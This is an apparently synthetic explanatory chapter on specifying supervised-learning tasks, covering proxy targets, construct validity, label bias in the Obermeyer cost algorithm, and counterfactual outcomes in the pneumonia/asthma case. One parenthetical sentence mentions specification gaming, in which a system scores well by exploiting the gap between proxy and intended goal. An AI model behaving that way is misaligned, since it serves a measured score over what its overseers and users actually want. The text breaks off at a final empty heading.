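# Turning real-world goals into machine-learning prediction tasks

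## What it means to specify a prediction task

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses past examples with recorded answers to find a rule for predicting some quantity. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as the prevalent method for building predictors from data. Before training starts, somebody has to decide exactly what the program should predict, for whom, how far ahead, and how to score the result. These decisions, written down in full, are the task specification. People usually start with a goal instead, such as getting hospitals through an epidemic or finding out whether a forest is healthy, and no dataset has a column for such a goal.

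### How supervised learning works

Suppose a health agency wants to forecast hospital admissions for flu. Its data form a table with one row for each region in each past week. Each row contains inputs, or features, written X, such as recent admissions and the time of year. It also contains a label, written y, which is the number of flu admissions in that region the following week. Training is the search for a function f that takes a row's inputs and returns a number close to its label.

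"Close" needs a definition, and the loss function provides it by attaching a numerical penalty to each error. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, write the quantity that training minimises as the average penalty L over n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

The best prediction depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose hospitals admitted 20, 20 and 80 people in three past weeks with identical inputs. If the penalty is the squared error, the best single prediction is the mean, 40. If it is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 20. A manager who must never run out of beds needs a different penalty from one who must not pay idle staff, and probably neither squared nor absolute error suits either of them.

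A very flexible function can overfit, which means it reproduces its training rows almost perfectly but predicts new weeks badly. A function that is too rigid underfits, which means it misses real patterns. To check for both problems, developers hold some rows back from training. They use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and leave a separate test set alone until the end. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set for any decision about the model. Developers judge finished models by computing an evaluation metric on held-out rows, and this metric may differ from the loss. For yes-or-no predictions, the obvious metric is the share of wrong answers. But the usual training methods work by small adjustments, and that share changes in jumps, so developers train on a smoother loss and count the wrong answers afterwards.

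### The choices in a task specification

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, an interview study of fifteen data scientists in health care and education, separate the prediction task from the problem formulation. The prediction task is only the mapping from inputs to a target. The formulation connects that mapping to the goal, including how people turn predictions into decisions. A full task specification covers both:

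- **Unit:** what one row stands for, such as a patient, a hospital or a region in one week.
- **Population:** which of those units the predictions should cover.
- **Time horizon:** how far ahead the prediction looks.
- **Inputs:** what people will know at the moment they need the prediction.
- **Target:** the recorded quantity to predict.
- **Loss function:** the penalty that training minimises.
- **Evaluation metric:** the number for comparing finished models.
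- **Validation data:** the held-out cases, which might come from a later winter or another hospital.
- **Intended use:** who will act on the prediction, and how.

A mistake in any one of these can undermine a sound model. In November 2026 the Welsh Government forecast about 28 new weekly flu admissions by the end of the month for Hywel Dda, a health board that runs several hospitals in west Wales. Wallace (2026) warned in *Flu admissions expected to rise at Hywel Dda hospitals* that the figure was not a prediction for Bronglais, the board's hospital in Aberystwyth. A ward manager there who prepared for 28 patients would have used a reasonable forecast for the wrong unit, the whole board instead of one hospital.

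### One goal, three tasks

Many health services now have the goal of keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed this winter. Kirby and Jones (2026) reported in *Thousands fill hospital beds as early flu wave sweeps England* that flu patients filled an average of 3,834 English hospital beds a day in late November 2026, compared with 1,717 in the same week of 2025. A health agency, an emergency department and a family doctor could each turn that goal into a supervised learning task, but their tasks would be quite different.

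| | Weekly admissions by region | Overload alarm | Each patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A region in one week | An emergency department in one hour | One patient |
| Target | Number of new flu admissions | Whether the waiting room passes a set limit | Whether the patient goes into hospital |
| Horizon | Two weeks | 4 to 12 hours | 90 days |
| Inputs | Recent admissions, time of year | Recent arrivals, hour, weekday | Age, illnesses, earlier admissions |
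| Possible metric | Size of the error in admissions | Overloads caught, false alarms raised | Match between stated risks and what happens |
| Decision | Where to send staff and supplies | Whether to call in extra staff today | Whom to offer early care |

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs a version of the regional task. For winter 2024–25, the agency chose its targets with hospital operational managers and forecast daily admissions 14 days ahead for each local NHS area (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*). It also issued the forecasts in a simpler form, as the probability that admissions would rise by at least 20%, fall by at least 20%, or do neither. A hospital capacity manager may want the local number, while a national policymaker may care more about the direction. Which forecasts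 are better can depend on who will use them, because forecasts that score well on counts may score poorly on direction. In the same evaluation, the agency's combined flu forecasts scored 47% better on national counts than alternative combinations that the team built afterwards from the same models, but on average 22% worse on direction.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Jones, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm already in use at a Mayo Clinic emergency department in Minnesota. An hour counts as "red" when 31 or more patients are waiting. The model estimates the chance of red 4, 8 and 12 hours ahead, and the department's leaders get an email when that chance exceeds 0.8. The team first tried a threshold of 0.5 and raised it to cut false alarms. Red hours made up 12.3% of the record, so an alarm that never sounded would be right almost 88% of the time, which makes plain accuracy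 a poor metric. When the team tripled the weight on red hours in the training loss, the share of red hours that the 8-hour model caught rose from 30% to 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at roughly 63 to 68%. Staff used the alerts to move resources around, but the team did not evaluate whether patients then waited less.

For the patient-level task, Rijk, Platteel and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic factors and prediction models for hospitalisation and all-cause mortality in adults*, reviewed models that cover adults who see a family doctor with a chest infection and that predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. There is an obvious customer for such a model. The UK government is giving family doctors £40 million to support up to 300,000 frail and vulnerable patients earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Flu hospitalisations almost double* (2026), and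 somebody has to choose the patients. (Whether early support would keep a given patient out of hospital is a what-if outcome, and a different thing to predict from that patient's risk.)

A doctor cannot use a regional count to decide which patient to phone, and a warning twelve hours ahead comes too late to order a region's supplies. These three tasks are also not the only ones that could serve the goal. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of that one problem. Length of stay was the most common target. Other teams predicted waiting time, occupancy, scores on a crowding index, or "boarding", when admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no ward has a bed for them. Because the targets varied so much, the reviewers could make only limited comparisons of how well the models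 worked.

### The outcome people want and the outcome on record

None of these targets is the thing named in the goal. Stephenson, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling NHS winter pressures due to respiratory disease*, point out that winter pressure depends on how long patients stay as well as on how many arrive. Older patients often need social care before they can go home, and delays in arranging it keep beds occupied. Staff also fall ill more in winter. A region could receive a perfect admissions forecast and still run out of beds because patients who are well enough to leave are waiting for social care.

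*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) gives a notation for this gap. The intended outcome, Y*, is what the people with the goal want to know. In the winter example, it might be "patients come to harm because the hospital cannot treat them in time". The dataset has no column for this, but it does have recorded outcomes, U, such as positive tests, admission dates, waiting-room counts and lengths of stay. People then write a rule, g, that turns some of these into a proxy target, Y = g(U). At the Mayo Clinic, g counts the people waiting and returns "red" when the count reaches 31. At UKHSA, g counts inpatients with a new positive test from the past 24 hours. Finally, a model, f, predicts Y from the inputs, X.

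The same pattern also occurs outside hospitals. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff, cannot say how to measure that, and settles for predicted sales figures because sales are easier to monitor.

Testing f is routine. Developers compare the predicted colour with the recorded one for a thousand held-out hours and count how often they match. To test g the same way, they would need a thousand hours that someone had correctly labelled as dangerous or safe for patients, to compare with the 31-patient rule. They have no such labels. If they did, they would train on them directly and g would be unnecessary. Guo and colleagues conclude that g "cannot be trained or evaluated using data".

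Data did have some bearing on g, because the Mayo thresholds came from a historical analysis of how crowding affected patient flow and safety. But this kind of evidence is indirect. Records of harm are also incomplete proxies, and someone has to argue that they are the right ones to use. These arguments concern construct validity, the degree to which a proxy target measures the concept it stands for, and a test score cannot replace them. The 68 to 70% accuracy that Jones and colleagues report measures how well f predicts the colour of an hour, not whether 31 was the right threshold.

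### Telling a wrong specification from other faults

A poor specification is only one reason a model might disappoint its users. The model may also fit badly, which held-out data will usually show. Jones and colleagues tried a neural network in place of their first model and got 69% accuracy, about the same as before, so poor fit was probably not the problem. A more likely cause is the inputs, which covered the calendar and past arrivals but left out free beds on the wards. That omission would be a flaw in the specification, though not in the target.

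Another possibility is that the data are mislabelled, meaning that the records of U are themselves wrong. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, lists 33 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week. A count from incomplete reports can fall below the true number of admissions. A correct number exists, and officials can get closer to it by collecting the missing reports, but test scores may not reveal that they need to. Passi and Barocas observe that if the training and test labels contain the same error, a developer cannot see when the model is making mistakes.

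Conditions can also change after training, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. *Evaluation of the impact of COVID-19 pandemic on hospital admission* describes models that predict a patient's risk of hospital admission after a common infection, using English primary care records from 2019 to 2022. During the pandemic, virtual consultations became common and recorded infections fluctuated. The researchers relied mainly on models trained on pre-pandemic data and called for regular updates. Developers can detect this problem by watching for a drop in model performance as new labels come in.

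A wrong specification can survive all of these checks. The labels are accurate, f fits well, nothing has changed, and people still get a good prediction of something other than what they needed. More data or a larger model may improve the prediction of Y, but the distance between Y and Y* stays where it was. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "specification" for the job of getting a designer's wishes across to a machine-learning system precisely, and compares the difficulty to that of King Midas, who got what he wished for and not what he wanted. (Specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting the gap, is the Midas problem under strong optimisation.)

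Bad labels can be hard to distinguish from a bad target. Developers of policing software often use arrests as a proxy for crime. Passi and Barocas treat this as a labelling problem, since arrests are a racially biased record of crime. One could equally say that the labels are accurate records of arrests and the developers chose the wrong target. Which description fits depends on how the developers defined Y. Writing that definition down helps a team tell the two problems apart, so that it doesn't keep cleaning data when it needs to change the target.

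### Relevance and predictability

Guo and colleagues require a proxy target to be relevant to Y* and reasonably predictable from the available inputs. A target can meet one requirement without the other. The number of hospitals Wales will have next week, for example, is easy to predict but not useful. The date of the winter peak would be very useful to Welsh planners, but according to the Welsh Government's *Science Research Evidence*, a background paper on its winter modelling, the two-week projections cannot estimate it accurately.

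Most real choices of prediction task are a compromise between what people want predicted and what a model can predict reliably. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians would like a warning 12 hours before it begins, when there may be too few signs for a model to detect. A warning 6 or 3 hours ahead matches their goal less closely, but it may do more good if they can rely on it.

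Choosing well among such options seems to take knowledge of both the field and AI. UKHSA settled on 20% as a meaningful change in admissions after consulting the people who use its forecasts, and a modeller could not have worked that out from the admissions data alone. Building and testing models is how people learn whether past arrivals can support a 12-hour warning, or whether a metric would give a good score to an alarm that never sounds. The thesis to test is therefore that a usable target must be both relevant and predictable, and that judging this takes both kinds of knowledge.

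One person may have both data science skills and domain expertise. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed only data scientists with graduate training in health care or education, or at least a year of industry experience in one of those fields. The interviewees also considered how simple a target was, what it cost to collect, and whether it would work at another institution, all of which the thesis leaves out. One team that built an essay-scoring tool gave up a more valid design with several targets because the code was too fragile to deploy widely.

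It is also unclear how much judging relevance requires a human. Guo and colleagues believe people are better suited to it, but when they compared a text-similarity program with four student judges, the program agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and somewhat better on one of the two topics. The students were judging survey questions about student life, which they knew firsthand. Relevance might be harder to judge in settings such as an intensive care unit or a forest.

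## Proxy targets and what they measure

Psychologists and political scientists use the term "construct" for something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology, and have to measure through something they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) proposed that computer scientists borrow these fields' methods. An intended outcome such as "patients come to harm because of crowding" is usually a construct, and a proxy target is an attempt to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach stress that no single check can establish construct validity, which is how well a proxy measures its construct. A team needs several kinds of evidence, and a proxy can do well on one kind and badly on another.

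### Kinds of construct validity

If the intended outcome is danger to patients from crowding, a team could test the Mayo Clinic's 31-patient rule for "red" hours in at least six ways.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A possible test of the 31-patient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Show nurses a sample of hours and ask whether the colours look right |
| Content | Does the proxy cover the whole concept and nothing else? | List what makes crowding dangerous, such as very sick patients or too few staff, and see what a head count leaves out |
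| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Compare red hours with hours that score high on a validated crowding index |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up a different concept? | Check whether red hours are mostly hours with many minor injuries |
| Predictive | Does it predict other things that the concept should affect? | Check whether patients who arrive in red hours get worse more often |
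| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | See whether staff start moving patients into corridors to keep the count at 30 |

Jacobs and Wallach list a seventh kind, hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity. A team can check predictive validity before training any model, by comparing the recorded colours with something outside the rule, such as later deaths. Predictive validity is therefore different from a model's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse.

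A proxy also needs to be reliable, meaning it gives similar values when the thing it measures has not changed. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which turn changes in pupils' test scores into a score for the teacher. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents, which is a failure of convergent validity. Two cases can't show how often such models fail, but people who knew these teachers could tell that something was wrong without seeing the mathematics.

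### Random and systematic label error

Suppose a team trains a model with squared error as the loss, so that the best prediction for people with the same inputs X is the mean of their labels, written E[Y | X]. Each label equals the intended outcome plus an error:

Y = Y* + (Y − Y*)

Averaging both sides over everyone with inputs X gives:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

The first term on the right is what the team wants to know. The second is the average label error among people with those inputs. (Y and Y* must be in the same units, so a team that uses dollars to measure illness first has to decide how many dollars a unit of illness is worth.)

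Suppose four people with identical inputs all have a health need of 10. If the records show 8, 9, 11 and 12, the errors cancel and the model predicts 10. If the records show 7 for all four, the model predicts 7. With four million people, random errors like those in the first case would cancel almost exactly, but the systematic error in the second would still leave the average at 7. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

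The team needs more data to average out random error in the labels. Random error also lowers the test score, because a prediction of 10 counts as wrong against labels of 8 and 12 even when the true value is 10. Systematic error may not lower the test score at all, because the test labels contain the same error.

Some systematic errors do little damage. If every record were 3 points too low, the model would still rank people correctly, and a programme for the neediest 3% would still select the right people. Errors do harm when their average varies with X, because the model then learns the error as if it were signal and scores some kinds of people too low compared with others.

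Errors in yes-or-no labels rarely cancel out. If doctors miss a quarter of diabetes cases at random and never diagnose a healthy person, a true risk of 1.8% appears in the data as 1.35%. If screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, as one analysis suggests, patients with that true risk would wrongly fall below the threshold. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, studied this problem in a sample of about 18,000 adults from a US health survey. The survey included a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes. They trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, then checked its predictions against a label that also used the blood tests. The model underestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Unequal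 access to doctors is a likely reason for the difference.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B have the same health needs, spread evenly from 0 to 20. People in group A spend 1 unit on care for each unit of need. People in group B spend 0.7, perhaps because they live further from a clinic or can't get time off work. A programme for people with high needs uses spending as its proxy target and accepts anyone whose predicted spending is at least 8. Suppose also that the model predicts spending perfectly.

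The programme accepts people in group A once their need reaches 8, but people in group B only once 0.7 × need reaches 8, at a need of about 11.4. Someone in group B with a need of 11 spends 7.7 and is turned away, while someone in group A with a need of 8.5 gets a place. The programme accepts 60% of group A and 43% of group B, although the two groups are equally ill.

The label error here is zero in group A and −0.3 × need in group B, so it is largest for the sickest people in group B. Hiding group membership from the model may not help, because last year's bills also reflect how much care people use. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 5.6 would fix the problem, but finding that number requires measuring need separately from spending.

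*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which the team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries remain. In this example, the whole gap between the groups would remain.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Something very similar happened in American health care. Many health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Its makers wanted to find the patients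 with the greatest health needs, and they trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. (What a programme really wants to know is who would benefit most, which is a what-if outcome. The usual assumption is that the neediest patients benefit most.)

The researchers studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial product in this detail, but this team had the inputs, the training target and the scores, as well as records of what happened to the patients. They could therefore compare each score with the patient's costs in the following year and with the patient's health, which they measured using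 laboratory results and the number of active chronic conditions.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for its programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

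Black patients resembled group B. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors as possible causes, but their data do not separate them.

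To see how much this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions.

The team then trained three new models that differed only in the label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

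| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the third. A developer who compared the models on total cost would have picked the first. That comparison was standard at the time. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This metric could not reveal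 the flaw in the cost label because it had the same flaw.

The hospital referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who were supposed to provide a check by considering whether the programme would help. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Although the doctors had the medical knowledge to recognise a sick patient, their review barely made up for the poor choice of target.

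The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a handbook Obermeyer later co-wrote, calls this kind of problem "label choice bias," a mismatch between the ideal target and the biased proxy the algorithm predicts. According to the handbook, this bias is far more common than the other kind it covers, in which an algorithm has the right target but predicts it badly for underserved groups.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the new label included health and the test counted health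 conditions. The result still shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the measured bias without a new kind of model. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were working on a better version for future release.

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a later review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, still describes predicting costs as a common strategy for choosing patients. It also discusses a similar fault in the Framingham Risk Score, which predicts coronary heart disease, though doctors wanted to know about cardiovascular risk in general. The score left out heart failure, which Black Americans have at higher rates. In the terms used above, the target lacked content validity. Later models added more conditions, and the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations now include heart failure.

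### When leaving out inputs helps

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that a useless input does no harm. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that doctors' best decisions can only get better or stay the same when they know the probability of an illness given more facts about the patient. This holds when the probability is for the illness itself, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that it can fail when the model predicts a proxy.

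Suppose a court wants to know whether someone will commit another crime but has data only on arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how much crime people commit, the person under heavier policing probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and so is probably less likely to commit another. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and knows the neighbourhood will therefore raise this person's score when it should lower it. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

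To state the result in general, let X be the inputs that the model keeps and Z the input in question. Compare two models, both trained on the proxy Y, by their mean squared error on the intended outcome Y*:

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

Here V is the variance that Z adds to the predictions among people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and Y*, again among people with the same X, so it shows whether Z moves the predictions in the right direction. V is never negative, so if Z changes the predictions at all and C is zero or negative, the model without Z is more accurate about what people want to know, even though it is worse at predicting the proxy.

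When Z is a single input with a linear effect on the predictions, leaving it out helps if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the intended outcome, Y*, in the other. Leaving Z out can also help when both correlations have the same sign. By the formula, if one more unit of Z raises the predicted proxy by 2 points, dropping Z helps whenever the same unit goes with a rise of less than 1 point in Y*.

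The result holds only when the label error is related to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra inputs help as usual if the proxy equals the intended outcome plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. A developer can calculate the correlation between Z and the proxy from the data. The correlation between Z and Y* is harder to estimate because Y* is missing from the data. Someone has to measure Y* for at least a small sample, or know enough about policing or medicine to make a sensible assumption about the correlation.

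The team's own test on 25,918 felony arrests shows how much depends on that assumption. They had no data on undetected crimes, so they simulated them. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

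The same researchers could also check the answer in one case, because Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of their hospital data. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other on only the 128 inputs that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

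This result comes from one dataset, and the researchers already knew that past costs partly reflected access to care. Dropping inputs at random would not work as well. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises developers to focus on the target, arguing that a model with a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. That advice is compatible with the theorem. The 128-input model reduced the damage, but it still predicted cost, which is a bad label.

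### If every measurement is a proxy

One could object that if every target is a proxy, calling a target a proxy is no criticism. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of temperature, which it defines as the average kinetic energy of molecules. People read temperature from thermometers, and nobody distrusts weather forecasts for that reason. Even measuring height requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes should count, and whether standing height is the right measure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

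Proxies can be wrong in different ways. The errors from a ruler are small, and they average out if the ruler is sound. Heights on dating websites are worse because, although both men and women exaggerate, men do it more often and by more, so repeated measurement will not give a fair comparison between them. Whether a proxy is suitable also depends on how it is used. An insurer that only wants to set next year's budget can predict costs with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because cost is the outcome it needs to predict. The same predictions become a problem when a hospital uses them to decide who is sick enough for extra care, because the error can push a patient across the cut-off.

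A stronger objection is that one can only measure a proxy's error against another proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues compared health-care costs with chronic conditions, but people who rarely see a doctor may have conditions that nobody has recorded. Comparing proxies is still useful when their errors have different causes. A blood test given to everyone in a survey does not depend on how often people visit a doctor, so it can reveal cases that doctors missed. Two crime-risk scores that rely on arrests would probably give similar results, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this similarity gives a false sense of security because both scores miss the same unrecorded crimes.

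Better measurement can't settle the matter when people disagree about the intended outcome. Coots and colleagues describe two kinds of model for lung cancer screening. One predicts who will get lung cancer, and the other predicts how many years of life screening would add. Some researchers worry that the second kind puts Black patients at a disadvantage because their average life expectancy is shorter, partly for reasons such as income and where they live. Even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't resolve this worry, because a health system still has to decide whether to find the most cancers or add the most years of life.

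## Predicting what happens and predicting what an action would change

A hospital can record every death correctly and still have the wrong labels for deciding whom to treat. Its records show whether each patient lived or died under the care they received, but a doctor choosing between treatments needs to know how a new patient would do under each one.

### What-if outcomes

Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient or not. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome the patient would have with treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. These are called potential outcomes or counterfactuals. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Each patient's record contains Y(1) if the doctor treated them and Y(0) if not, but never both.

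If a model is trained on these records with squared error, it estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for people with inputs X under whatever mix of care they received. A decision-maker may instead need E[Y(0) | X], their average outcome if none of them had the treatment. For a bad outcome such as death, this is the baseline risk. Or they may need E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average effect of treating these people. Either of these can be the intended outcome, Y*, and the recorded outcome is then only a proxy for it, even when both are about death.

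### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known example from a large project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, their neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

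The project also tried a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

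The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Suppose every patient was cared for either at home or in intensive care, and that within each column the two groups were equally ill.

| | 1,000 patients with asthma | 1,000 patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 900 | 100 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 (5%) | 4 (4%) |
| At home | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths at home | 30 (30%) | 108 (12%) |
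| All deaths | 75 (7.5%) | 112 (11.2%) |

Patients with asthma are at greater risk under either kind of care, but a smaller share of them die overall because nine in ten get intensive care. If the hospital sent everyone home, 30% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others would die. The recorded death rate understates the risk at home by 22.5 percentage points for patients with asthma and by only 0.8 points for everyone else. Testing a model on held-out patients would not reveal the mistake. They received the same pattern of care, so a model that predicted a 7.5% risk for patients with asthma would match their death rate exactly.

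The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They still rejected the neural networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let the researchers change the weight on asthma by hand.

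Two decades later, Caruana's team trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original study had not recognised. The team suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too.

A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but it doesn't show what the correct weight is. Setting the asthma weight to zero gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as a similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Choosing a positive weight requires evidence about how patients with asthma do without intensive care.

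### Tal's argument about accuracy

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the pneumonia case is an example of a common problem. Target specification bias, as he calls it, is a mismatch between the variable that decision-makers have in mind and the variable that the labels represent. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who choose treatments want to compare how patients would do if they all received the same care.
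2. A patient's actual outcome depends on both the patient's condition and the care, and the condition affects which care the patient gets.
3. Even perfectly recorded outcomes therefore differ from the outcomes that decision-makers want to know about.
4. Developers usually measure accuracy by how well predictions match recorded outcomes.
5. They therefore overestimate how accurate the model is for the decision it is supposed to help with.

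Tal calls the practice in step 4 the "label-matching conception of accuracy". It has the great advantage that a developer can count matches without knowing anything about medicine, but a model that reproduces every label gets a perfect score even if the labels record the wrong thing. The same argument applies to diagnosis. Developers of skin cancer tools often use biopsy results as labels, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage of the disease. A doctor wants to know what a timely and accurate test would find, which may differ from what past testing found.

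Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 1 needs more detail, because "the same care" could mean several things. In the invented table, the two groups differ little if everyone goes to intensive care (5% and 4%) but a lot if everyone is sent home (30% and 12%). Tal accepts that a doctor may need a separate prediction for each option. Step 5 also depends on how the model will be used. If past care had cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, the model would still rank patients correctly, though its probabilities would be too low.

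People use a medical model to help with a decision, and Tal argues that the model's labels stand in for what they want to know. One could object that machine learning only promises to find patterns in the world as it is, so it is unfair to mark a model down for failing to predict a world that never existed. Tal replies that this confuses the labels with the target. The reply is a good one when someone offers the model as a guide to treatment, but it has less force when people only need a forecast.

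Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to radiation from a caesium atom that is free from all outside disturbance, including gravity, magnetic fields and heat. No laboratory can produce such an atom. More than a dozen atomic clocks approximate the definition, and physicists treat none of them as exactly right. They estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, for example by varying the density of its atoms and calculating what the frequency would be at zero density. They then correct for the difference and include the correction's uncertainty in the clock's stated error.

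On this view, developers should agree with decision-makers on a what-if outcome and specify what must be held constant. They should then test hypotheses about how actual care differed from that what-if scenario, and report the model's accuracy against the what-if outcome with a margin of uncertainty. Developers also need someone who knows how the hospital works, because more records from the same hospital would not help when its doctors would have treated patients with asthma the same way.

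The comparison with clocks is a little optimistic, because a physicist can change the density of the atoms and watch what happens, whereas Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data. Tal also acknowledges that machine-learning methods for reporting this kind of uncertainty are at an early stage.

### Missing outcomes and predictions that change outcomes

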